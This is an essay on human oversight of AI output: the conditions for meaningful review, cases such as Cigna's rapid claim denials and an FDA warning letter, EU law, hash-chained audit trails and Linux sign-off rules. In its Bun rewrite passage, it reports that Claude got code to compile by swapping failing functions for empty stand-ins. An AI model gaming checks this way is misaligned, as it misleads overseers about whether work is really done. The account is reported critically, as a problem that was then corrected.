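Time and freedom to refuse are mostly about control, and the other conditions are about knowledge. Practitioners have similar lists, such as the one in *The Integrator Advantage*. In *Who's in control of your business?*, Vincze (2026), who runs a company that sells AI governance services, calls a reviewer's oversight "accountability theater" when such conditions are missing. But such lists don't show whether the conditions matter equally, or what a signer still has to answer for when one is missing.

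### Taking away one condition at a time

Suppose the reviewer knows accounting, has enough time and could refuse, but has access only to the draft, and nothing in it shows that 14 percent is wrong. It would be unfair to blame them for not finding the true figure. But if they tick "figures traced", they assert something they know to be false, when they could have sent the report back with a note that they had no way to check it.

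Much the same is true of a reviewer who has the accounts open but only four minutes to read them. They know the check is unfinished and can say so.

A reviewer who lacks only understanding may not realise that they can't check the work properly. Suppose an AI-written summary says that sales rose 14 percent. The accounts show that ordinary sales rose 4 percent, and that the total rose 14 percent because it includes the one-off sale of a warehouse. The reviewer finds the 14 percent figure, takes it as a match, sees no reason to refuse, and signs in good faith. Whether they are to blame depends on whether they should have realised that they didn't understand the accounts well enough. If not, the person to question is whoever gave them the job.

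Suppose the reviewer traces the figure, finds that it should be 4 percent, and tells the manager. The manager replies that the report goes out today and that people who hold up reports don't last long at the firm, so the reviewer signs. This reviewer did the check properly and knows more than any of the others, which makes the signature harder to excuse. The threat partly excuses it, and the manager is now more to blame than the reviewer. The sign-off is also worthless to the client, because the reviewer would have signed whatever the accounts showed.

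If an approval form just has a box marked "reviewed", the reviewer may think it covers wording and arithmetic while the manager thinks it covers sources. The reviewer then does everything they thought they had agreed to do, and the manager relies on a source check that nobody made. Most of the fault lies with whoever designed the form, although either the reviewer or the manager could have asked what the box covered.

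Freedom to refuse matters more than the other conditions. A reviewer who has it and knows they lack time or access can decline to sign. If they sign anyway, they are answerable for the signature, though not for failing to do an impossible check. Without that freedom, a lack of time or access is close to a complete excuse. But freedom to refuse doesn't help people who don't realise what they are missing, so the organisation has to make sure beforehand that its approvers understand the material and know what they are signing.

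### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) proposed a more demanding test in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, a philosophical paper prompted largely by the debate over autonomous weapons. The first condition, *tracking*, is that a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The second, *tracing*, is that at least one person involved in the system's design or use must understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

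In an approval chain, the "system" is the AI model together with the people who check it. We can test whether the system tracks a fact that ought to matter by changing that fact and seeing whether the outcome changes. If the report would go out with a growth figure of 14 percent whatever the accounts showed, the chain doesn't track the accounts. A firm could check for this by planting known errors in some drafts and counting how many get through.

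A reviewer's approval rate is a poor measure of how well they check drafts. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 drafts contain a serious error. A reviewer who catches every error approves 990 drafts, and one who never looks approves all 1,000. Their approval rates, 99 and 100 percent, differ by only one percentage point.

One person is enough to satisfy the tracing condition. If the department head understood the AI system's weaknesses and accepted responsibility for them, the process would pass even if the reviewer and the manager had no idea what they were signing. But the argument for approval chains is that *every* supervisor stays answerable, which would require each of them to meet the condition.

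### Signing a denial in 1.2 seconds

In 2023, ProPublica reported on a system that let doctors at the American health insurer Cigna reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Software called PxDx flagged the claims and a doctor signed the denials. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied roughly 60,000 claims in a single month, which would take 20 hours at that average speed.

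These doctors were qualified, so the main problems were that they had too little time and did not see the file. The arrangement also fails the tracking condition, because nothing in an unopened file can change the decision.

Cigna said it created the system to speed up the approval of certain routine claims. When a plan doesn't cover a test for a given diagnosis, the file may contain nothing that would change the result, and this may be true of many claims. In those cases a rule made the decision, and the doctor's signature wrongly suggests that someone exercised medical judgement. It would have been more honest, and probably safer, for a doctor to spend a few days examining the rule and then sign the rule itself.

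The doctors also worked quickly on the cases they did read. A later ProPublica article, republished by the doctors' group PNHP, describes internal dashboards from early 2022 that listed a handling time of four minutes for a prior authorisation, the approval insurers often require before an expensive procedure. Decisions about hospital discharge were supposed to take four and a half minutes. Day, a former Cigna doctor, recalled messages from medical directors saying they couldn't do the cases in four minutes, "Not if you want to do a good job". According to the headline, Cigna threatened to fire a doctor who said her bosses had pressed her to work too fast. If so, it is also doubtful that the doctors were free to refuse.

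Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023, alleging that it had rejected hundreds of thousands of insurance claims without the individual examination that state law required. Judge Dale Drozd later rejected some of their legal claims but let them file a fourth amended complaint, as Hilton reported in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. A joint filing in *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp* (2026) showed that the two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and its witnesses were to testify only once for both this case and a similar class action in Connecticut. The case had not reached a trial on what the doctors did or whether it was lawful.

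California's legislature acted sooner. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids state-regulated health plans and insurers from letting an AI system, algorithm or other software tool deny care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or other licensed health professional who is competent to evaluate the clinical issues may do that, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. The law covers access and understanding fairly directly. It sets no minimum review time, but a doctor could hardly consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds.

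### Approving a program nobody could read in full

Cigna could have given its doctors more time by hiring more of them or denying fewer claims. But sometimes an AI system produces so much that reading all of it would defeat the purpose of using the system.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes such a case. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a popular toolkit for running JavaScript programs, and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. In May 2026, he supervised up to 64 instances of Anthropic's AI model Claude at a time as they translated Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had 535,496 lines of code, not counting comments, and the translation took 11 days, or about 48,700 lines a day. To read the original in those 11 days, someone working ten hours a day would have to read 1.35 lines every second. To read the 1,009,272 lines that the finished change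 added, they would have to read about two and a half lines a second.

Approval in this case can't have meant "I have read this and it is right". Sumner approved three other things instead.

The most important was a set of tests. Bun already had more than 60,000, which made nearly 1.4 million individual checks on one version of Linux. The tests were written in a different language from Bun itself, so they could run unchanged on the new version. Before adopting the new code, Sumner confirmed that every test passed on all six platforms and that the tests were not being skipped.

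Sumner also approved a process. Whenever one instance of Claude wrote code, at least two others checked it for faults, seeing only the changes and none of the author's reasoning. When a problem recurred, Sumner corrected the instructions instead of the code. For example, Claude at one stage got code to compile by replacing the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. Sumner told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

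Third, Sumner read a large sample of the new code side by side with the old, partly to see whether the AI reviewers were catching the differences.

This meets the five conditions better than the volume of code would suggest. Sumner had written the first version of Bun and was free to abandon the experiment, which at first seemed unlikely to work. The approval also meant, fairly clearly, that the new program passes every test the old one had to pass and that the process that produced it was sound. One engineer can know enough to assert that. Sumner also treated merging the code as a separate decision from releasing it, and at that point was confident enough only to merge.

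But tests can't catch what they don't cover. The translation introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. One was a temporary value Claude had left in the code, with a comment saying it was a stand-in. This value cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded. Anyone who read the comment would have had reason to ask about it, but the tests all passed. However, the new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one, so the older way of working had let plenty of errors through too.

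The consulting firm could do something similar with its figures. A program could compare every number in a draft with the client's documents, and the reviewer could approve the comparison and a sample of the results. That would very likely catch the 14 percent. It would help little in deciding whether the manufacturer is worth the price. Nobody has a test for that, so someone still has to read the argument and judge it.

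### An omission that reading would not reveal

Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small Michigan company, made homeopathic drugs and used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and production records. The US Food and Drug Administration inspected the company in October 2025. In the resulting warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the agency told the owner that anyone who uses AI to help create such documents must review them for accuracy and for compliance with manufacturing rules. It cited the company's failure to do so as a violation of an existing regulation on quality control, 21 CFR 211.22(c). The letter was the agency's fourth to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026).

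The inspectors had also found that the company distributed its drugs without first validating its manufacturing process, or showing that the process reliably gives the intended result. The owner replied that she hadn't known the law required this, because the AI agent had never told her.

The approver in this case lacked understanding and didn't know it. Reading the documents more slowly would not have helped, because the problem was an omission. The FDA did not treat her ignorance as an excuse. If the company resumes production, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear anything an AI agent produces or recommends. In a very small firm that person could be the same owner, who might miss the same omission. The agency's advice to hire a qualified consultant addresses this risk more directly, though it concerned the firm's violations in general. AI was only one of the problems.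 Inspectors also found insects and filth in the factory, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes.

### When the law looks past the person who decides

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based *solely* on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions include cases where the person has explicitly consented. An organisation might hope to avoid the rule by having an employee confirm each result.

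The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked how the score worked. SCHUFA outlined the method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions.

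The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court was also worried that if only the lender counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. This is a version of the problem of many hands, and the Court dealt with it by giving legal duties to SCHUFA, which had the information.

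The test is therefore how much the output determined the result, and a person's involvement at the end doesn't settle that. The ruling doesn't specify how much independent judgement would be enough. It shouldn't be read to mean that frequent agreement proves a person did nothing, because a careful checker of a very accurate system will nearly always agree with it. The ruling covers only decisions about individuals, so it wouldn't help the consulting client.

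The EU's AI Act tries to ensure in advance that oversight will work, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. A tool that drafts reports on companies would not normally be one of them. An organisation can't escape the classification by adding a human reviewer, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of draft European Commission guidelines.

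Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable overseers to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse what it produces, and stop it safely. For certain biometric identification systems, two people must normally confirm a match separately. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", and to keep the system's logs.

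Measured against the five conditions, this list is good but incomplete. It covers understanding and the power to override but doesn't mention time, although "necessary support" could include it, and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. Neither article protects an overseer who refuses approval more often than the employer would like. Article 14 is also mostly about understanding the AI system, whereas the consulting firm's reviewer needed to see the manufacturer's accounts. Neither article defines what a person asserts by approving an output.

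Both articles put duties on companies and other organisations, but none on the person doing the overseeing. Deployers may also be tempted to comply only on paper. An article from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports that teams asked to document human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

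| Systems covered | Oversight duties apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk because of their use, such as hiring or credit (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems for public authorities that were on the market before the dates above | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Other systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt from these rules unless their design later changes significantly, so some could remain exempt for years.

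The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the amending text, shows that the amendments left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged. But the Commission can now limit Article 14 for AI in certain regulated products if other EU law gives equal or better protection. The amendments also weakened a separate duty to train staff. Organisations must support their staff's "AI literacy" but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

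### Can oversight rules make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, which experiments can test, and that the policies give a false sense of security. Because a person will review its output, an agency can adopt an algorithm that would be hard to defend by itself. When the algorithm goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that person, who had little influence over the choice of algorithm or how it worked.

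Johannes Walter, an economic researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, says too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea" and assume they can stop worrying about the AI once somebody is looking over it.

Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan. Under the same rule, the consulting firm would have to test its reviewer by planting false figures in some drafts before relying on the review, and find another method if too many got through.

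Someone who favours approval chains could reply that a simpler rule would restore answerability, by giving every approver a personal duty to refuse any output they can't properly check. A signature would then always mean that somebody had been able to check the output, and an approver who signed anyway would have no excuse. The courts treated Joe and Kula roughly this way in Kansas.

Such a duty would also put pressure on the organisation. At four minutes per claim, a Cigna doctor working 160 hours in a month could read 2,400 claims. A doctor with a duty to refuse the rest would have left about 57,600 of that month's 60,000 denials unsigned. Cigna would have had to find the equivalent of 24 more doctors, pay the claims, or openly admit that a rule was deciding the claims. Any of these would be better than 60,000 signatures that mean very little, and the burden would fall on the company that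 chose the system.

The reply works only if people can refuse without being punished, and a duty alone doesn't protect them. If the employer can dismiss anyone who slows the work down, the duty makes the approver choose between losing their job and breaking the rules, which is the blame-shifting that Green describes. Doell, the junior lawyer in *Lexos*, was in much this position. A refusal also has to stop the output. If the manager can pass the report to another reviewer who will approve it, the client still gets the false figure.

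Even with those protections, the duty works only for people who realise they can't check something. It would have worked for the reviewer with no access to the accounts. It probably would not have worked for Purolea's owner, who didn't know anything was missing, or for the reviewer who mistook the wrong 14 percent for the right one. Green's demand for evidence suits these two cases better, because a test with planted errors can expose a gap in understanding that the person would never have reported.

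## What an audit trail can and cannot show

An investigator can see from the three entries in the consulting firm's audit trail whom to question about the false growth figure. The entries don't show whether the analyst gave the AI system the manufacturer's accounts, whether the reviewer looked for the figure's source, or whether the manager knew that nobody had traced it.

### What to record about one report

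The firm could settle most of these questions by recording more at each step, as in these invented entries.

| What the trail records | Example | What an investigator could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Name, version and settings of the AI system | Which other reports came from the same version |
| Prompt | The analyst's instructions, and any the firm's software added | Whether the analyst asked for a source for each figure |
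| Sources | A market summary, but not the accounts | Where the 14 percent could have come from |
| Output and edits | The first draft and every later version | Whether the AI system or a person introduced the figure |
| Checks | "Sums recalculated. Growth figure not traced: no access to accounts." | What the review covered |
| Approval | The manager's name, the time and the exact version approved | Whether anyone changed the report afterwards |
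| Reasons | "Approved untraced because the client needs it today." | Whether the manager knew about the gap |

The entry about checks matters most for matching a failure to a person. With it, the reviewer has an excuse and the manager doesn't.

The firm should also keep the draft, because running the same prompt again may produce different text. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, a November 2026 article by Piernot and Ana Jankov, notes that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs but not the model version, the documents it retrieved or the configuration that shaped the result.

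### Making changes visible

A trail is weak evidence if the people it describes can rewrite it. The usual protection is a *hash*, a short code that a program calculates from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, while changing a single character gives a completely different one. Each entry in the trail carries the hash of the entry before it, and the program calculates the new entry's hash from both:

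$$h_i = H(e_i, h_{i-1})$$

Here *eᵢ* is the content of entry *i*, *H* is the hash function and *hᵢ* is the resulting hash. The hashes below are made up and have only four characters. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces hashes of 64 characters.

| Entry | Content | Hash of the entry before | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analyst, 14:05: draft generated | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | Reviewer, 16:40: sums checked, figures not traced | 7c1e | b209 |
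| 3 | Manager, 17:15: approved | b209 | 44fa |
| 4 | Manager, 17:30: report sent to client | 44fa | e83d |

Suppose the client complains, and the reviewer changes entry 2 to "figures traced". The hash of entry 2 becomes, say, 51d7, but entry 3 still contains the original hash, b209. Anyone who recalculates the hashes will find the mismatch.

A reviewer who controls the whole file can get around this by recalculating entries 2, 3 and 4, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. The new chain is consistent, but it no longer ends in e83d. To detect the change, somebody else needs a copy of that original last hash. The firm could give the client a copy by printing the hash on the report. The copy would also reveal whether somebody had deleted entry 4, which the chain alone would not, because the three remaining entries still form a valid chain.

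These safeguards don't help if an entry was false when the reviewer wrote it. A reviewer who enters "figures traced" at 16:40 without opening the accounts has recorded a lie, which the hashes make harder to remove.

### A working design

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) presents a small open-source version of such a trail. Programs attached to an organisation's AI software report events such as a training run, a new deployment or a change of settings. A log stores these events in a hash chain, and an auditor's tool recalculates the hashes and identifies the first mismatch. The auditor can also retrieve every event for a given model or deployment.

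People record their decisions in the same log. They can approve something, waive a normal control, or attest to a fact such as a dataset's licence, and each time they give their name, reasons and any conditions. An organisation could require an approval in the log before anyone deploys a model.

Ojewale and colleagues connected their software to a common training tool and a web server, and published a sample log. This shows that a programmer can add a trail to existing systems with little code. They call the overhead modest but give no measurements, and they did not try the software in a working organisation. Their two cases, a bank's mortgage chatbot and an assistant that drafts doctors' notes, are hypothetical. They leave the question of whether people behave differently when a trail exists to later research, so the paper provides no evidence for the premise about care.

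They also write that recalculating the chain confirms that nobody has cut it short. That claim is too strong for a plain hash chain like the one in their software, as the deleted entry 4 shows. But their broader design allows for digital signatures and outside timestamping services, which would help.

The design mainly covers the AI system's history, such as which version was running and who approved it. To protect privacy, the software stores hashes of individual requests and responses, with an optional short preview. An investigator can use a hash to confirm that a prompt is the original, but can't use it to recover a lost prompt. The consulting firm would have to store the full text and limit who can read it.

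### How Linux developers sign for code

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, have used a public approval chain for more than twenty years. A developer emails a proposed change, called a patch, to the maintainer responsible for that part of the kernel, who may pass it to another maintainer further up the chain. The author and each person who passes the patch on add a "Signed-off-by" line with their name. The documentation of Gerrit, a code-review tool, reproduces an older kernel text that describes these lines as a way to track who did what when patches pass through "several layers of maintainers".

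According to *Sign your work*, a copy of the Linux kernel's rules, anyone who adds a "Signed-off-by" line to a patch certifies that they wrote it or otherwise have the right to pass it on as open source. A maintainer who hasn't altered the patch may rely on the certification of whoever sent it, so several signatures can rest on one person's word. The signer doesn't certify that the code works. Kernel developers have a separate "Reviewed-by" line for people who have examined a patch and believe it is sound, but these reviewers don't guarantee it either.

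A July 2026 patch to the kernel's rules on AI, *coding-assistants* by Christian Brauner (2026), shows how the lines build up. Brauner signed as the author, and Lorenzo Stoakes, Jeff Layton and Jori Koolstra each added a Reviewed-by line. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the documentation, then signed when he accepted the patch. A reader can therefore tell the two people who passed it on from the three who vouched for its content, which isn't possible with the consulting firm's "reviewed" box.

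The record is also hard to falsify. Git, which kernel developers use to store their code, identifies each change by a hash that covers the hash of the change before it. Altering an old sign-off would therefore change every later hash, and thousands of people have copies to compare.

### Who may sign AI-assisted code

The current rules in the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* bar AI agents from adding a Signed-off-by line, because only a human can legally certify where the code came from. The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licence, sign it, and take full responsibility for it. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that the policy came out of a 2025 meeting of maintainers and took effect with Linux 7.0.

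Developers found it much harder to agree on disclosure. The original rule required an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI system and its version. Brauner's patch shortened this to "LLM", for large language model, on the grounds that the names were free advertising and gave maintainers little information. Layton wanted to drop the line because not everyone used it and nobody had a clear purpose for the data. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), another senior maintainer, replied that he already found it useful for many patches. But one developer, quoted by Stoakes (2026), pointed out that nobody could enforce the rule because people can deny having used AI. Corbet added, in the discussion of Brauner's patch, that at least one maintainer was deleting the lines before applying patches.

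By October, Kroah-Hartman had changed his mind. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that only about 10 percent of 18,533 recent changes carried the line, although developers are thought to use AI far more widely. Some contributors hadn't heard of the rule, and others ignored it on purpose. Maintainers meeting in Prague on 8 October decided to end the requirement, and the current documentation no longer contains it.

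The headline of Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) overstates the change. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, which the proposal did not change, still ask people who submit largely generated code to name the tools, include or summarise the prompts, identify the affected parts, and explain how they tested the result. The change removes a standard line from the code's permanent history, and maintainers now prefer these details in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches.

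LPAR's blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026) objects that when serious defects turn up, it will be hard to tell whether AI-generated code caused them. According to LWN, Kees Cook made a similar point in 2025, when he said a tag would help if developers ever needed to find every patch made with a particular tool. That is a good reason to keep such a record, but in July the line stopped naming the tool and so no longer served this purpose. So many people also left the line out that a maintainer could infer almost nothing from its absence.

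The sign-off makes developers answerable for their code but doesn't create much legal liability. The guidelines call for submitters to understand and defend everything they send in, and maintainers may reject the work of anyone who can't. A developer who keeps submitting bad code also loses the maintainers' trust. But the kernel's licence offers the software without any warranty and excludes liability for damages as far as the law allows, so a company whose servers crash because of a bug would have great difficulty recovering its losses from whoever signed the patch. If a developer submits code stolen from an employer, however, the employer could sue over the copying, and the signature would be evidence that the developer had vouched for the code's origin.

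A signature does not replace review either. In October 2026, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, posted a set of ten patches for which Anthropic's Claude Code had written the code and the tests. According to a report quoted by Slashdot, reviewers then found a race condition, a fault that depends on the timing of events, and raised concerns about how the code frees memory. These reviewers could read the code and were willing to contradict the most senior person in the project. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, by contrast, Cranford didn't check the citations his supervisor had added.

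### What the law requires people to keep

The EU's AI Act requires organisations to keep some records, but only for high-risk systems, and not before December 2027. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically, so that people can spot risks and monitor how the systems operate. Providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26(6)) must each keep the logs under their own control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period.

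These logs are mostly about the system. Article 12 requires them to identify the people who verified a result only for certain biometric identification systems. A lender could therefore have complete logs for a credit-scoring system that don't show which employee approved a refusal, or why. Six months is also short. The consulting client took months to discover the error, and people who lose money through negligence can often sue years later. (These duties wouldn't normally cover the consulting firm's tool anyway.)

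Courts sometimes require more record-keeping. Judge Kang's standing order in California makes lawyers who use AI keep records such as their prompts. In the *New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, a federal magistrate judge in May 2025 ordered the company to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. Such an order can't recover output that was already deleted, and it covers only what the AI system wrote. Disputes in an approval chain are usually about what people did with the output afterwards.

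### A click is not a check

A log entry such as "Reviewed, 16:40" shows that somebody logged in as the reviewer clicked a button at 16:40. It doesn't show how carefully that person checked the output. Doctors at the health insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial they signed, and each denial would have left the same kind of entry.

The firm could get better evidence by automatically logging when the reviewer opens the accounts. But people can open a file without reading it, and logging every file an employee opens is a form of surveillance. Ojewale and colleagues warn against using audit trails to justify surveillance. It would be less intrusive to ask the reviewer for details they can get only by looking at the accounts, such as the growth figure and its page number. A reviewer who has to enter "4 percent" is likely to notice that the draft has 14. An AI tool could also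 fill in these details, so the entry wouldn't prove that the reviewer had looked.

Another approach is to test the checking itself. A colleague could retrace the figures in a random sample of approved reports, but this finds errors, not skipped checks. A reviewer who skips a check on a report that happens to be correct looks exactly like a careful one. Suppose one draft in 100 contains a false figure, and the reviewer never looks. The chance that a sample of 100 reports contains at least one false figure is

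$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63,$$

so more than a third of the time the sample would give a reviewer who checks nothing a clean result.

Planting errors works much faster. If the firm puts a false figure in each of ten drafts, a reviewer who traces only half the drafts has about one chance in a thousand of catching all ten. Occasional lapses are harder to detect, since a reviewer who traces nine drafts in ten would still catch all ten errors 35 percent of the time. Someone who knows where the errors are must also stop them from reaching a client. The firm learns only about the kinds of error it plants, so a reviewer who catches every wrong number might still be misled by the warehouse sale.

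### Records written for the file

Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits can become rituals that reassure people whether or not the work has improved. Auditing spread through British public life in the 1980s and 1990s without much evidence that it worked. Auditors often examined an organisation's systems of control instead of the work itself, and organisations learned to produce whatever records the auditors wanted.

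An auditor could easily do the same at the consulting firm, by confirming that every report has three entries and every hash matches. Power was writing about audits of whole organisations, decades before anyone logged AI output. The argument suggests that a firm should be wary of treating complete records as evidence of good work, but it doesn't show that logs of AI output are useless.

People also write differently when they expect somebody to use the record against them. Suppose the reviewer suspects that 14 percent is too high. If the reviewer enters that doubt in the trail and the client later sues, the entry is evidence that the firm had a warning. Mentioning it to the manager in person is safer for the firm and more comfortable for the reviewer. If the manager says it will be fine, the trail shows two approvals and no record of the doubt. The emails and drafts that settled *Johnson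 v. Dunn* were useful partly because nobody had written them for an investigator.

Some people protect themselves by recording too much. A reviewer who adds "figures subject to confirmation" to every report always has an excuse, but a manager can't tell from that note which report has a problem.

The firm could ask every reviewer to state what they did not check, and bar the manager from approving the report until a named person has answered each recorded doubt with reasons. The kernel's rules for AI assistants similarly require an assistant that can't build or test its fix to say so, because maintainers waste too much time on untested fixes. The firm would also have to count a recorded doubt in the reviewer's favour, as in the reviews that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose. Someone other than the manager, such as an internal auditor or an outside company, should hold the log so that the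 manager can't remove an awkward entry.

These measures make it easier to be candid, but nobody can force people to write down what they would prefer to leave out. For example, the Assisted-by line took a few seconds to add and carried no formal penalty, in a project whose members are used to documenting their work in public, yet it appeared on only a tenth of the changes. The rate of omission is unknown because nobody knows how many of the other changes involved AI. A firm's trail will also miss anything employees do outside its own tools. Seth, in *Lexos*, used AI at work without disclosing it, and Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, ask how anyone can hold people accountable when they do this.

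### When another company has the evidence

Even a complete and honestly kept trail covers only what the firm can see. According to Piernot, the organisation that has to explain a decision often doesn't hold the evidence it needs. The company using an AI system, the software supplier, the cloud provider and the developer of the underlying model may each hold part of it. Suppliers update or replace their models, so a system that a company tested in spring may behave differently by autumn. Without version records, the company may not be able to find out which configuration produced a disputed result.

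Percy and d'Avila Garcez would deal with this through contracts. Each supplier would provide documentation and test results that its customers could legally rely on, and independent auditors would check the claims. A customer could also require its supplier to announce changes to the model and keep version records for several years. A small consulting firm probably has little power to get such terms from a large AI company.

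Ojewale and colleagues propose a way to link records without handing them over. A supplier would publish a digitally signed reference to an entry in its own log, with a few harmless details, such as the model version and a hash of the relevant file. An auditor could then confirm that the entry exists and that nobody has changed it since. To read it, the auditor would still need the supplier's permission, a contractual right or a court order.

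The gap matters more if the client blames the AI system for inventing the figure, because the important records may be at the AI company. If the client instead blames the people who approved it, the important evidence is whether anyone compared 14 percent with the accounts, which the consulting firm can record itself.

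## Do people check less when others check too?

An approval chain is supposed to make people careful by making each of them answerable for the output, but each also knows that someone else will check it. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, Lunsford said he would have read a motion more closely if he had been its only reviewer. Whether this effect matters depends on how much less people check when others check too, and on how much a second person's careful check would have added.

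### What a second checker adds

Suppose a reviewer catches 70 percent of the false figures in a firm's drafts and misses 30 percent. A second reviewer who is just as good and works independently will miss 30 percent of what the first missed. Together they miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent and catch 91 percent. A third such reviewer would raise the share caught to 97.3 percent.

Now suppose that sharing the job makes both people less careful, so that each catches only 45 percent. The pair then misses 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30 percent, which is what one careful reviewer would miss alone. The firm is paying for two reviews and getting the benefit of one. In general, if one person working alone catches a proportion *p* of the errors, a group of *n* people does no better once each person's rate has fallen to

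$$1 - (1-p)^{1/n}.$$

When *p* is 0.7, this works out at 45 percent for two people and 33 percent for three.

The 91 percent figure also holds only if the two reviewers don't tend to miss the same errors. Suppose a fifth of the false figures look right to anyone who checks them in the usual way, like the 14 percent figure that included the sale of a warehouse. A reviewer who catches 70 errors in 100 then catches 70 of the 80 that the usual check can catch. Two such reviewers will together catch about 79 of those 80, and adding more who check the same way can't raise the share of all errors caught above 80 percent.

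Engineers know well that a single failure can disable a system along with its backups. In 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 airliner exploded, and the debris cut all three hydraulic systems, which were meant to back each other up.

| Checkers | Each catches | Together they catch |
|---|---|---|
| One | 70% | 70% |
| Two, independent, with unchanged effort | 70% | 91% |
| Two, independent, with less effort | 45% | 70% |
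| Two, unchanged effort, a fifth of errors invisible to both | 70% | 79% |
| Two who miss exactly the same errors | 70% | 70% |

### Bystanders and co-pilots

In the classic experiment on diffusion of responsibility, reported in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) let people overhear what sounded like an epileptic seizure. Some believed they alone could hear it, and others believed that one or four more people, whom they couldn't see, were listening too. Those who thought others were listening felt less responsible and took longer to report the seizure. Before it ended, 85 percent of those who thought they were alone had reported it, compared with 62 percent of those who thought there was one other listener and 31 percent of those who thought there were four.

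That is a steep drop, but the bystanders' chances of acting combine, as they do when a second checker is added. If two bystanders each have a 62 percent chance of acting, independently of each other, the chance that at least one acts is 86 percent. For five bystanders at 31 percent each, it is 84 percent. So the victim would be about as likely to get help from a group as from one person.

Experiments on monitoring are closer to an approval chain than experiments on bystanders are. A bystander knows that something is wrong, but a reviewer who skips a check usually doesn't know whether there was an error to find.

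In two experiments in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018), people cross-checked an automated system while doing other tasks. Some worked alone. Others had a partner monitoring the same system, and Cymek told some of these pairs that only the team's performance would count. People in those pairs made fewer cross-checks and found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone. Even when Cymek combined the two partners' findings, the pairs did no better than one person.

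A drop of a quarter is smaller than the drop in the example, from 70 to 45 percent, which is more than a third. If partners missed failures independently, a drop of a quarter would cancel the benefit of a second person only where someone working alone catches about 89 percent of failures or more. At lower rates, pairs should still have caught more than one person alone, unless partners tended to miss the same failures or the experiments were too small to detect the advantage.

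In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka found a similar lack of benefit among students who flew a simulated aircraft, 48 of them alone and 96 in pairs. A computerised aid told them when to respond to their gauges and map, but it failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. On average, the crews missed 1.85 of the unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the wrong instructions. Having a second person made no significant difference to either number.

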